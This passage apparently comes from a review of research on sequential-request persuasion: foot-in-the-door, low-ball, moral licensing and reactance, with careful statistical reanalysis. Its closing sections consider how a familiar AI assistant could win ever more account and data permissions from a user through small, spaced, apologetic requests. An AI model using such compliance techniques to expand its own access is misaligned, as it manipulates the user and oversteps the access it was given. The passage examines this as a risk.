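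Five- and six-year-olds rarely chose the sorting, whether or not they had heard the first request. The difference between the groups approached statistical significance among seven- and eight-year-olds and was clearly significant among ten- and eleven-year-olds. This pattern counts against social reward as the whole explanation, since young children respond to thanks and praise too. It fits self-perception and consistency equally well. Dolinski points out that it may also fit Rittle's explanation, because a small child might not revise her view of helping after one incident.

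Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) tested consistency more directly. Participants filled in a questionnaire that measured how much they valued behaving consistently. A caller later asked some of them to spend 60 seconds answering three questions about television, then asked them to answer a 50-item questionnaire. The caller made only the second request to the control group.

| Preference for consistency | Agreed after the small request | Agreed when asked directly |
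|---|---|---|
| High | 33 of 50 (66%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Low | 45 of 66 (68%) | 49 of 69 (71%) |

The technique raised agreement by 16 points among people with a high preference for consistency and did nothing for the others. The consistency explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. On an ordinary two-sided test, chance would produce a gap of at least 16 points in groups this small about one time in ten. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of people is weaker still, because chance would produce one at least as large about one time in eight.

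If the contrast is real, a series of small requests would mainly move people who care about consistency, and an average over everyone would understate the effect on them.

### Does the self-image change first?

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a change in self-image from what people did next. Two later studies measured it. Dillard (1990) asked people to address envelopes for an environmental organisation. One to three weeks later, another experimenter gave some of them a questionnaire about protecting the environment and asked others to spend several hours building a hiking trail. Compared with a control group, those who had addressed envelopes had more favourable attitudes and agreed more often to work on the trail.

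Dillard measured attitudes in some people and agreement in others, so his results can't show whether changed attitudes led people to agree. Suppose 100 people address envelopes. Afterwards, 20 of them care more about the environment, and a different 20 agree to work on the trail when they would otherwise have refused. Average concern for the environment and the rate of agreement both rise, although nobody agreed because of a changed attitude.

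Gorassini and Olson (1995) therefore measured both self-image and agreement in the same people. Participants spent five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, rated how altruistic they were, and were then asked to take part in a time-consuming study. They rated themselves as more altruistic than a control group did, and they agreed more often. But Dolinski reports that the people who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely to agree than the control group. The additional agreement came from people whose self-image had not changed.

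This is the strongest evidence against self-perception, although it isn't conclusive. People were randomly assigned to hear the first request, but not to change their self-image. People who had thought themselves unhelpful had the most room to change, and they may have been less likely to agree from the start. If so, a real effect could have raised their rate of agreement only to the control group's average. Seeing oneself as altruistic may also have been the wrong belief to measure if people had instead come to see themselves as cooperative, or as interested in research.

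Gorassini and Olson concluded that the first request activates an attitude people already hold, and that people then see that refusing the second request would conflict with that attitude. Mary Harris had similarly suggested in 1972 that a first favour reminds people of a general duty to help others. Such an effect could not grow without limit over a long series of requests, because a reminder can only make people act on values they already have. It should also fade as people forget the reminder, unless later requests renew it.

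### What happens between the two requests

Dolinski's point about the many other requests people hear each day is a particular problem for self-perception. He says self-perception could work over two weeks only if participants experienced nothing else in between. A woman who answers a survey in the morning may ignore another one in the afternoon. If she infers from the first that she is helpful, she should infer from the second that she is unhelpful, and her opinion of herself would keep changing throughout the day. Yet research finds that people's beliefs about themselves are fairly stable.

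Dolinski's solution is that people draw the inference only when the second request arrives. They carry out small requests almost automatically, and somebody who tells a stranger the time doesn't go on to wonder why. A difficult second request makes her stop and think. She may then remember that she recently agreed to something similar, notice that nobody had forced or paid her, and conclude that she is the kind of person who does such things. In the days between the requests, she only has to remember the first favour, not maintain a new self-image.

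Researchers could test this version by reminding people of the first favour just before the target request, which should strengthen the effect. People who have forgotten the favour should show no effect. Similar requests should also work best, because one reminds people of the other. The road-sign experiment only partly supports this, because even the petition about California's beauty worked. For this version to explain that result, residents would have had to connect the petition with road safety.

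### A test in 39 laboratories

Self-perception theory assumes that people draw conclusions about themselves from what they do freely, and discount what they do under instruction. Much of the research on this assumption comes from work on a rival theory, cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions conflict and change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. In the standard experiment, called induced compliance, participants write an essay supporting something they oppose. Researchers had long reported that participants' attitudes move towards the essay's position when they feel free to refuse, and much less when they don't.

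Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled the study on a 1983 experiment with 10 people in each group, which had found a very large effect (d = 2.40 standard deviations). At most of the universities, the essay topic was a rise in tuition fees. The researchers reminded one group that writing an essay in favour of the rise was voluntary, and simply told another group to write one. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider.

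| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in favour, with a reminder of free choice | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| Essay in favour, under instruction | 4.44 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, with a reminder of free choice | 6.91 | +0.47 |

The reminder made people feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. After the essay, the attitudes of free and instructed writers differed by d = −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance had put the average effect at 0.51 or 0.81. However, support rose about half a point more after an essay in favour of the policy than after a neutral one. Students who had freely argued for the policy were still firmly opposed on average, at 2.6 out of 9.

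Many older studies left out participants who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side. These people probably held the firmest views, so Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis. They still found no significant effect of choice in a second analysis that excluded these participants.

One explanation for the failure, from Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, is that students in the instructed group felt moderately free, so they too may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues, who include leaders of the replication, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings of freedom in their instructed groups, yet researchers had taken those studies as support for the theory. In a reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues, students who felt freer changed their attitudes more after writing in favour of the policy. But students with strong opinions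 may feel less free to write against them and also be less likely to change them, which would produce the same pattern even if choice had no effect.

Another criticism was that a short unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that such a task could weaken would rarely appear in ordinary life. Dolinski's objection about the freezer is much the same.

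The team does not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, because it tested only one kind of experiment. Its survey of 104 studies of this type also gives reason to doubt the earlier results. Excluding the replication, the median study had 13.5 people per group, while detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance.

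The replication bears only indirectly on the foot-in-the-door technique. Nobody made a second request, and the researchers measured participants' opinions right after the essay. Participants also argued against their own views, whereas most people don't object to answering questions about soap. Both lines of research rest on the assumption that people change more when they act freely than when they have an outside reason to act. In foot-in-the-door research, the evidence for that assumption comes partly from small, old experiments like those of Zuckerman and Uranowitz. A much larger test of the assumption found no effect, so the striking percentages from those experiments deserve less confidence.

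Vaidis and colleagues give a different reason for doubting self-perception. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote a neutral essay, and self-perception theory doesn't involve such feelings. But people can feel uncomfortable and still draw conclusions from what they do. The bigger problem is that the study found no effect of choice, which both theories had predicted. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which would not require free choice.

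### Does a changed self-image last?

Researchers disagree most deeply about what a person carries from one request to the next. In Freedman and Fraser's explanation, doing a small favour slightly changes how a person sees herself, and this affects every later decision. A second favour can then build on the change made by the first. This is the explanation that would allow small influences to compound, but it is also the one that Gorassini and Olson's results and the freezer objection challenge most.

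In Dolinski's version, a person who agrees to a small request keeps only a memory of it, and uses that memory to infer what she is like when a difficult request makes her think. Twenty earlier favours would give her more to remember than one, but she may recall only the latest or the most similar. She could become more willing with each request without any lasting change in how she sees herself.

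A researcher could tell these versions apart by randomly assigning people to do one, five or twenty favours, then asking them weeks later how they see themselves, before anyone makes another request. If self-image builds up, those who did twenty favours should describe themselves as more helpful than those who did one. If people infer that they are helpful only when they face a difficult request, the groups should give much the same answers until then.

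## What happens when the cost rises after a person has agreed?

In most foot-in-the-door experiments, people finish the small favour before they hear the larger request, so a woman who has answered questions about soap can refuse the two-hour visit without breaking a promise. Isenberg and Brauer class low-ball with foot-in-the-door as a strategy in which an undemanding act leads to a more demanding one, but the car buyer can avoid the extra 500 dollars only by going back on his word. Low-ball experiments therefore show how often people keep an agreement when its terms get worse.

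### The 1978 experiments

Robert Cialdini, John Cacioppo, Rodney Bassett and John Miller noticed American car salesmen using the low-ball technique and tested it on students in 1978. In the first of their experiments that Dolinski describes, they invited students to take part in a psychological study that started at 7 a.m. They told the control group the start time straight away. They told the low-ball group only after those students had agreed to take part, then asked whether they were still willing. In the low-ball group, 56 percent agreed to the early start and 53 percent turned up, compared with 31 percent and 24 percent in the control group.

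*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) lists 34 students in the low-ball group and 29 in the control group. About 19 low-ball students must therefore have agreed to the early start, and 18 of them kept the appointment, so they were not just saying yes to avoid an awkward moment. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 29-point difference in attendance runs from about 6 to 52 points.

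In another experiment, researchers asked students in dormitories to display a charity's posters in their rooms, which meant collecting them from the ground floor within the hour. Students in the low-ball group learned about the trip only after they had agreed, when the experimenter searched his bag and said he had run out of posters. Six out of ten complied, compared with two out of ten in the control group.

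Cialdini and colleagues also tried taking away a benefit instead of adding a cost. They offered students a choice of two studies and promised two hours of course credit for the less attractive one and one hour for the other. Most students (81 percent) chose the less attractive study. The researchers then said there had been a mistake and that both studies were worth one hour. After hearing this, 61 percent still chose the less attractive study, compared with 31 percent in the control group.

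When the researchers pressed students hard to choose the study with the extra credit, only 41 percent stuck with it after the credit disappeared. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the technique works only when people agree freely. That conclusion is strong, given that the rate was still 10 points above the control group's. The 39-laboratory replication found that free choice had no effect on attitudes, but this does not settle the matter, because keeping a promise is different from changing an opinion.

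### The average effect

Burger and Caputo searched a database of psychology research for low-ball studies in English-language journals. They found 19 comparisons between a low-ball group and a control group that heard the full cost at the start. When they pooled the participants, 53.7 percent of people in the low-ball groups agreed, compared with 32.6 percent in the control groups. The effect had a phi of .21 and an odds ratio of 2.41, making it slightly larger than the foot-in-the-door effect, which has an r of .17.

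Adding up raw counts treats 19 experiments as one, so a study with many people in its low-ball group and few in its control group can distort the comparison. In a 1987 study by Robert Joule, which tried to get people to cut down on tobacco, 48 of 64 people agreed after a low-ball, compared with 1 of 24 in the control group. The overall distortion is small. If we compare each low-ball group with its own control group and give larger studies more weight, the average advantage is 22 percentage points, compared with 21 in the published totals. The individual studies also add up to 20 more people in each group than the published totals show. Correcting this error lowers both agreement rates by about a point and leaves phi at .21.

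The results behind the average also vary widely. The low-ball group agreed more often than the control group in 15 of the 19 comparisons. Its advantage was 71 points in Joule's study, but in a 1979 study of buyers by Motes and Woodside, one low-ball group agreed less often than its control group by 15 points.

Burger and Caputo made no correction for publication bias, so the true average is probably lower. But the two largest comparisons, each with more than 130 people per group, found advantages of 23 and 17.5 points, so the effect doesn't seem to come only from small experiments with lucky results.

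*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) covered 23 studies and 4,733 people, more than twice as many people as Burger and Caputo had. Its average r was lower than theirs, at .16, but its odds ratio was slightly higher, at 2.47. The two measures can move in different directions because r depends more than the odds ratio does on how common agreement is and how evenly people are split between groups. If a third of people would accept a request when asked directly, an r of .16 implies that about 49 percent would accept it after a low-ball, and an odds ratio of 2.47 implies about 55 percent.

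The 2016 meta-analysis also found stronger effects when the action took a lot of effort, and when the requester waited before making the target request. If delay does strengthen the technique, an agreement can still influence people when the cost rises some time later. But as with foot-in-the-door, the experiments with a delay may have differed from the others in other ways too.

### How far the cost rises

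Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) tested whether the size of the rise matters. According to Burger and Caputo, the researchers asked people to give money to the American Cancer Society and, if they agreed, asked them to give a further sum to a special cancer programme. The two sums always added up to $2.

| First request | Further request | Gave $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 50 cents | 15 of 37 (40.5%) |
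| $1 | $1 | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 50 cents | $1.50 | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| $2, asked directly | – | 10 of 38 (26.3%) |

After the smaller rise, 40.5 percent of people gave $2, compared with 10.8 percent after the larger rise and 26.3 percent in the control group. With groups this small, neither low-ball group differs significantly from the control group, but the 30-point gap between the two low-ball groups is much harder to attribute to chance.

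It is less clear that the size of the rise caused the gap. Because the total stayed at $2, people who faced a smaller rise had also promised more money at the start. Someone who has agreed to give $1.50 may feel more committed to the charity than someone who has agreed to give 50 cents. To separate the effect of the rise from that of the first promise, a researcher would have to keep the first request the same and vary the final sum, with a control group for each sum.

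Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern in other studies and found five comparisons in which the cost rose by at least 50 percent. In these, 27.6 percent of people agreed after a low-ball, compared with 35.5 percent of those asked directly. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .17), so it doesn't show that large rises backfire. But the results make the usual 20-point advantage for the low-ball very unlikely.

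This test was not independent of Wang's study, because Burger and Caputo used Wang's results to help choose the 50 percent cutoff and then included those results in the test. Without them, 37 of 100 people agreed after a large rise, compared with 39 of 100 who heard the full cost at once. There is still no advantage, but also no sign that the rise reduced agreement.

Results were mixed even when the request grew a lot. Katzev and Brownstein (1988) asked some people to answer 25 maths questions and then raised the number to 75. They asked others to answer 3 and then raised it to 10. The number at least tripled both times, but the low-ball group's agreement rate was 17 points above its control group's in one comparison and 13 points below in the other.

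There is less evidence that small rises work especially well. Only two comparisons involved a measurable rise of less than 50 percent. In those two combined, 60.3 percent of people agreed after a low-ball and 47.6 percent agreed without one, but the difference was not significant. Most of the successful experiments can't test this because their rise in cost can't be measured as a percentage, as when people learn that a study starts at 7 a.m.

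Burger and Caputo suggest two reasons why large rises might fail. People may compare the new price with the original and accept it only if the two are close. Or they may feel tricked, as they might if a $5 raffle ticket suddenly cost $15, and refuse out of reactance. No study had tested either explanation directly.

### Who raises the cost

Cialdini and colleagues thought that people who agree to do something become committed to the action itself. In 1981, Jerry Burger and Richard Petty suggested that people may feel committed to the person who asked. They promised students course credit for taking part in an experiment, then told them there would be no credit and asked again. Some students heard this from the same researcher as before, and others from a different one.

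| Who made the second request | Agreed when offered credit | Agreed without credit |
|---|---|---|
| Same researcher | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Different researcher | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| No earlier offer (control) | – | 4 of 20 |

Burger and Petty counted all 20 students in each group, including those who had refused the original offer, so drop-out cannot explain the result. The effect disappeared when a different researcher made the second request, though who asked should have mattered little if the students had felt committed mainly to taking part. The groups were small, but a gap of 11 to 3 would rarely arise by chance.

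The foot-in-the-door effect, by contrast, appears whether or not the same person makes both requests. This suggests that the two techniques work at least partly through different processes. If people comply because their self-image has changed, it should not matter who makes the second request, but it should matter if they comply because they feel obligated to the first requester.

In another of Burger and Petty's experiments, a man who said he represented the National Multiple Sclerosis Society asked students to hang a poster on their doors. He gave some of them a poster and told others that he had run out but would have one delivered soon. Within 15 minutes, either he or someone else came to the door. The visitor told the students still waiting that there were no posters left, but that they could help by volunteering that evening. These students volunteered more often than a control group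 only when the same man returned. Volunteering is a different task from hanging a poster, so commitment to the original task doesn't explain the result well. The students seem to have felt that they still owed the man a favour.

In a variant of low-ball called the lure, the requester also replaces the original action. Joule, Fabienne Gouilloux and Florent Weber (1989) offered students 30 francs to take part in an interesting experiment on emotions. When the students arrived, the researchers said they had cancelled it and asked them to join an unpaid memory experiment instead. Three times as many agreed as in a control group that heard only about the memory experiment. But these students had already travelled to the laboratory, so refusing would have wasted the trip. If the comparison left out students who had turned down the original offer, it also exaggerates the effect.

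### Saying yes aloud

In 2003, Jerry Burger and Tara Cornelius reported two experiments testing whether people must state their agreement to a first request for it to make them more likely to accept a higher cost. The requester interrupted some people before they could answer the first request, then told them the higher cost. These people agreed significantly less often than those who had already said yes aloud. Among people who had said yes or had the chance to, 39.7 percent complied in one experiment and 77.6 percent in the other, compared with 15.7 and 42.0 percent in the control groups.

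This makes it unlikely that low-ball works only by giving people a low price to compare with the higher one, because the people who were interrupted had also heard the low price. It doesn't show why a spoken yes matters. Burger and Caputo point out that saying yes aloud may strengthen a person's commitment to the action or to the requester. It may also make people worry that they will seem insincere or cheap if they back out.

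Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others’ Requests* explains the low-ball technique by cognitive dissonance and attributes this explanation to Cialdini. But Burger and Caputo report that Cialdini and colleagues tested the dissonance explanation in 1978 and rejected it in favour of one based on commitment to the action.

Agreement may also make people less careful about the terms. In three questionnaire studies by Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan, people said they would be less likely to take precautions, such as buying a warranty or shopping around for a better deal, once they understood an agreement to be final. This was true even when finality made no practical difference to the costs and benefits. A customer who has stopped comparing prices is less able to judge whether an extra 500 dollars is reasonable. But the respondents were only predicting their behavior, and none of them faced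 a price increase.

The requester's manner can matter even when the rise is small. In an experiment by Konrad Maj (2002), an employee of an academic bookshop offered students exam materials for $15, then returned at the end of the class and raised the price to $20, the same one-third increase as in Wang's most successful group. When he apologised and explained that he had confused two sets, 62.5 percent bought the materials. When he simply stated the new price, about 25 percent did, compared with 34 percent in a control group told $20 from the start. Dolinski takes this as evidence that people find it hard to disappoint someone who treats them with respect.

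### One rise or several

A persistent AI assistant could meet several of these conditions. It can ask for a little more each time, remain the same requester, and apologise whenever the terms change. Users often agree explicitly, by typing or pressing a button. But these experiments tested only one increase after an agreement, so they cannot show whether the technique would keep working over a series of increases.

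In Wang's study, researchers asked for a donation of 50 cents and then raised the request to $2 in a single step. Only 10.8 percent gave the full amount. Five successive rises of one third would bring a 50-cent request to about the same level, $2.11. If people compare each new request with the last one they accepted, many more might reach $2 in small steps. If they keep comparing it with the original 50 cents, or become suspicious when the request rises for a third time, small steps may work no better than one large one.

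## When does an earlier agreement make the next one less likely?

A person who has just done someone a favour may feel that she has done enough. Or she may feel that the requester is taking advantage of her and refuse out of reactance, one of the processes Burger lists. If these feelings grow with each request, a long series could end in refusal instead of a large concession.

### The same person, straight away

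In *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), people who had agreed to a small request heard a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone else. A control group heard only the larger request. People agreed less often than the control group when the same person made the larger request immediately, and more often in the other three combinations.

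Reactance could explain this. A woman who says yes and immediately hears a bigger request from the same person may suspect that the first request was a trick. She is less likely to connect the two if they come days apart or from different people. But she might also refuse without feeling pressured, because she feels she has done her share for this person.

If Chartrand and colleagues counted only people who had accepted the small request, the backfire is more convincing, because leaving out those who refused would have favoured the technique, yet agreement was still lower than in the control group.

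However, the meta-analyses of the 1980s found that the delay between requests and whether the same person made both mattered little. If an immediate second request from the same person usually backfired, the technique should have been less effective in experiments with no delay and in those with one requester. The backfire may therefore depend on something else, such as how obvious it is that the two requests are part of one plan.

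This result also seems to conflict with the low-ball experiments, in which students still agreed when the same researcher made the request more demanding right after they had said yes. But those students could refuse only by going back on a promise.

### Reminding people that they helped

If Dolinski is right that people draw conclusions about themselves only when the second request arrives, reminding them of the first favour should make them more likely to agree. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) found in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* that the effect of such a reminder depends on the person.

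Their first experiment, with 102 students, examined the resistance that people can feel when a second request comes too soon. Students who valued consistency highly overcame this resistance if the researchers reminded them of their earlier help. A second experiment, with 178 students, found the same effect among students who valued consistency highly. But among students who placed little value on consistency, doing the first favour and being reminded of it made them less likely to agree to the next request.

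If a reminder raised agreement by 15 points in half of a group and lowered it by 15 points in the other half, a researcher who didn't measure preference for consistency would conclude that the first favour had no effect.

### When help comes with the request

Requesters often give something before they ask, because people tend to return favours. In a 1994 field experiment by Bell and colleagues, which Macmillan describes in a psychology textbook, solicitors went door to door to raise money for an AIDS foundation. Giving people a gift worked, and so did making a small request first, but combining the two did not.

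If the gift comes first, a woman who then agrees to the small request can think she agreed because of the gift, so she has no reason to conclude that she is generous. This would resemble the effect of paying people for the first favour. Or she may feel that the small favour was enough in return for the gift, and that she is free to refuse the donation.

A surprise gift *after* the small favour could help to separate these explanations. She could not have agreed because of the gift, so if the first explanation is right, the two techniques should now work together. If people instead keep track of what they owe, she may see the gift as a return for her favour and feel no further obligation.

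### People who avoid being asked

Some people avoid a requester so that they don't have to refuse. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances to a supermarket before Christmas. The ringers either stayed silent or said "please give". More people gave when ringers stood at both doors and were hard to avoid. The spoken request greatly increased giving, but it also made many more shoppers avoid the ringer.

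This experiment did not test whether one agreement affects the next, but it suggests that a technique can lose agreements by driving people away. Sequential-request experiments can miss this loss because they usually measure only the answers of people who are there to be asked. For example, if a technique raises agreement from 20 to 30 percent but drives away 40 of every 100 people, the requester gets 18 agreements instead of 20.

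### Doing good, then doing less

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two explanations of moral licensing, the tendency to behave less well after a good deed. In one, good deeds earn moral credits that offset later lapses. In the other, they provide moral credentials, which change how a later act looks. For example, restaurant staff who had turned away a white couple for breaking the dress code were more likely to turn away a Black couple for the same reason, presumably because the earlier refusal made the later one look fair.

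The two explanations suggest different outcomes for a long series of requests. If people earn credits, each agreement makes it easier to refuse later, but each refusal uses up some credit, so agreement might rise and fall without building up. If people earn credentials, refusing doesn't use them up, and someone with a long record of helping can keep refusing without seeming selfish.

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, Amanda Rotella and colleagues found that licensing was not reliably stronger when the later act was morally ambiguous, although credentials should matter most when an act is open to more than one interpretation. They mainly wanted to know whether licensing depends on being watched. An audience should matter if people are protecting their reputation, but not much if they license themselves by proving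 to themselves that they are good.

The table gives their estimates of the effect as Hedges' g, a version of d adjusted for small samples. A positive number means people behaved less well after a good act.

| Experiments | Effects measured | g before correction for publication bias | g after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 155 | 0.21 | −0.08 or −0.02 |
| Nobody watching | 70 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
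| Others present, but not watching directly | 38 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Someone sees what the participant does | 11 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The corrected average for all experiments is −0.08 in the paper's text and −0.02 in its table, and neither value indicates licensing overall. The uncorrected results also suggest publication bias, since published effects averaged 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02. A 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues had put the average at 0.11.

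Some of the uncorrected effect may also come from the choice of control group. In some experiments, the control group did or recalled something bad instead of something neutral. These people may have behaved better afterwards to make amends, which would create a gap between the groups even if the others behaved no worse than usual. The average effect was 0.26 with this kind of control and 0.14 with a neutral one, although that difference could be due to chance.

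The effect among watched participants (g = 0.51) is equivalent to an r of about .25, which is larger than the average foot-in-the-door effect. Rotella and colleagues estimate that the data are about nine times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. But the 95 percent interval for g runs from 0.00 to 0.79, and the estimate comes from only 11 effects and 546 people. That is about 50 people per effect, compared with more than 200 among unwatched participants. With so few effects, publication bias is also hard to detect and correct.

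The experiments also differed in ways other than whether someone was watching. A convincing test would randomly assign people to do the same two tasks with or without an observer.

### Repeating a well-known licensing experiment

Xiao and colleagues repeated an experiment that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. Reviewers accepted the plan before anyone collected data, to guard against publication bias.

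Participants first chose one of five job applicants. The best candidate was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group, and the other four were always white men. Most people (81 percent) chose the best candidate. Participants then read about a second job, either a sales job in the cement industry that involved hard bargaining with builders or a police job in a unit where officers told racist jokes. They said whether the job suited one gender or ethnicity better. In the original study, people who had been able to choose the woman or the Black man expressed stronger preferences for a man or a white officer.

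After exclusions, the replication had 932 American participants. The table shows their average preferences on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 3 ("much better" for a man or a white officer). It leaves out the 58 people who preferred a woman or a Black officer.

| Best candidate in the first task | Preference for a man in the sales job | Preference for a white officer |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.73 | 0.82 |
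| Black man | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| White man | 1.10 | 0.96 |

Having a Black man as the best candidate had almost no effect on preferences for a white officer (d = 0.04). Having a woman as the best candidate made people less likely to favour a man for the sales job (d = −0.39, confidence interval −0.62 to −0.16), which is a consistency effect, the opposite of licensing.

The consistency effect was also specific to gender, since choosing from a list with an outstanding Black man did not change preferences for a man in the sales job. This fits the idea that people carry over a particular attitude rather than a general sense of being fair. But reading about an outstanding woman might have changed people's answers even without a choice. The researchers would need a group that read the same list without choosing anyone to test whether the choice mattered.

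Xiao and colleagues note that a reviewer doubted whether choosing the best candidate proves anything about a person's morals. If it doesn't, the experiment is a poor test of licensing. The experiment also took place online, where Rotella and colleagues found little licensing. That could explain why the original effect failed to appear, but not why it reversed for gender.

Xiao and colleagues cite two other failed replications. In one, people who wrote positively about themselves did not donate less to charity. In the other, people were no more likely to cheat after buying green products.

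### Badges and slogans

Token support means backing a cause in a way that takes little effort, such as wearing a badge or liking a post. Critics call it "slacktivism" and worry that people who give it will feel they have done their part. But asking someone to wear a badge can also be the first step in the foot-in-the-door technique, which relies on people being more likely to accept a larger request after agreeing to a small one.

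Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, tested whether the effect of a small act of support depends on people's motives. Participants read one of two stories. One was about helping an elderly person and was meant to make them think about helping others. The other was about trying to impress a job interviewer and was meant to make them think about how they came across. Some participants then performed a small act of support for blood donation. The researchers expected this act to lead to more help after the first story and less after the second.

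In the first study, 184 people at a Swiss university read one of the stories, and an assistant asked some of them to wear a small badge. She then asked everyone to volunteer for a few hours in a blood-donation campaign. Among people who had read about helping, the odds of volunteering were about four times as high with the badge as without it. For example, if 20 percent volunteered without the badge, about 50 percent would volunteer with it. Among those who had read about the interview, the badge made no clear difference. But the badge's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups of readers, so the study doesn't show that motive mattered.

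Most people who accepted the badge never wore it. The assistant asked them to volunteer right after they accepted it, so any effect must have come from agreeing to wear it.

The second study, run online with 145 people, replaced the badge with writing a slogan and measured whether people intended to give blood. The slogan had no significant effect after either story. The third was run on campus with 154 people before a real blood drive. Writing a slogan again had no significant effect on intentions. But among people who had read about the interview, the odds of later reporting that they had gone to donate were about 90 percent lower for those who wrote a slogan. The confidence interval is very wide, from a 99 percent reduction to a 7 percent reduction.

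The increase in the first study and the decrease in the third each appeared only once. The three studies included ten comparisons between people who had performed a small act of support and people who had not, and two were significant. If the comparisons were independent and the small act had no effect, chance alone would produce at least two significant results about one time in twelve. Moussaoui and colleagues pooled the studies and found d = 0.31 after the helping story and d = −0.26 after the interview story, but both confidence intervals included zero.

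The stories may not have changed people's motives as intended, either. In the second study, people who read about the job interview scored slightly *lower* on wanting to make a good impression than people who read about helping.

Little other evidence suggests that token support reduces further help. Moussaoui and colleagues describe one experiment in which people who posted a comment on a campaign website were less willing to join an offline action. Other researchers compared public with private support and interpreted the difference as slacktivism, but in two of their studies, people who had shown support did not differ significantly from a control group that had not.

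### From one green act to another

Behavioural spillover is the effect of one behaviour on another. A person who starts recycling might also drive less, or might feel entitled to an extra flight. A company that persuades customers to make one environmentally friendly choice may gain or lose overall, depending on which response is more common.

Rotella and colleagues' collection of experiments included 13 effects concerning the environment, from 3,712 people. Before correction for publication bias, the average effect was g = 0.13 in the direction of licensing, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.35, so the experiments don't show whether one green act makes another more or less likely. They also come from research on licensing, and spillover studies designed to find consistency could give a different average.

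The meta-analysis found no significant difference between licensing within one area of life and licensing across areas. If licensing occurs at all, this result gives no reason to expect that changing the subject between requests would prevent it.

### How both effects can appear in one literature

The true effects in the licensing experiments vary so much that some should run opposite to the average. Before correction, their average is 0.21 and their standard deviation is about 0.32. If they follow a bell curve, about one in four experiments has a true effect in the direction of consistency. If the average is actually near zero, about half of the experiments do.

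How researchers label and search for studies can make the two effects look more separate than they are. Researchers may label a study as consistency or foot-in-the-door if a good act leads to more help, and as licensing if it leads to less. Rotella and colleagues searched for terms such as "moral licensing" and "moral credentials", so they probably found mostly studies by researchers looking for licensing.

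Researchers have suggested several conditions that determine whether an earlier agreement makes the next one more or less likely. Rotella and colleagues emphasise reputation. They argue that keeping a good reputation is easier than earning one, so someone who has already impressed an observer can do a little less without losing that reputation. A new observer knows nothing about the earlier act, so the person has to earn a reputation again.

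Reputation could explain why people in Chartrand's experiment refused the same requester but not a new one. But people agreed more often than the control group when the same requester waited two days, even though their reputation with the requester should have lasted that long. Reputation may explain part of the backfire, and annoyance at the quick second request the rest.

The evidence that preference for consistency matters is more direct, because Guadagno and colleagues found opposite effects in people who differed on it, while the evidence for motive is weaker. *When altruistic decisions shape egoistic motives* summarises research on repeated charity appeals and reports that people usually keep their original reason for giving when the same charity asks twice, but tend to change it when a different charity asks. If motive determines which of the two effects occurs, people may keep responding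 in the same way to a single requester.

### A familiar assistant that asks often

Some of these conditions apply to an assistant whatever it asks for, while others depend on when and how it asks.

| Condition | Effect on the next agreement | Does it apply to a familiar assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Same requester asks for more at once | Can lower it | Yes, if it makes two requests in one session |
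| Same requester waits for days | Can raise it | Yes, if it spreads its requests out |
| Help comes together with a small request | May cancel the effect of the small request | Often |
| Requester mentions earlier agreements | Raises or lowers it, depending on the person | Only if the assistant brings them up |
| Someone watches the person do a good deed | May lower it | Rarely |
| People can easily avoid the requester | Fewer people hear the next request | Yes, if users can turn suggestions off |

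The assistant that managed the man's bank account made many of its requests weeks apart. In Chartrand's experiment, agreeing to one request made people less likely to agree to a second if it came right away, but more likely if it came two days later. Reactance might therefore lead him to refuse an assistant that asks for five permissions in one afternoon, but not one that asks for a new permission every month.

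Moral licensing probably won't make him much more likely to refuse the next request either. Most of the experiments concern acts that benefit other people, such as donating or treating job applicants fairly. Letting software read his bank statements mainly benefits him, so he has no reason to feel that he has done a good deed.

The gift experiment gives more reason to expect resistance, because the assistant helps him in the same conversations where it asks for more access. He can tell himself that he shared his statements because the assistant was useful, not because he is someone who trusts software with his money. But if he agrees because it helps him, he may keep agreeing as long as it stays helpful, even if his earlier agreements have no effect on later ones.

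## Do longer series of rising requests move people further than a single step?

Few researchers have tested what a second, fifth or tenth step adds to the first. The longest graded series comes from research on obedience, in which an experimenter tells people to give someone stronger and stronger electric shocks.

### Two small requests before the target

In 1981, Goldman, Creason and McCall added a step to the foot-in-the-door technique and called the result "two feet in the door". A longer procedure like this is evidence of compounding only if it moves people further than one small request does.

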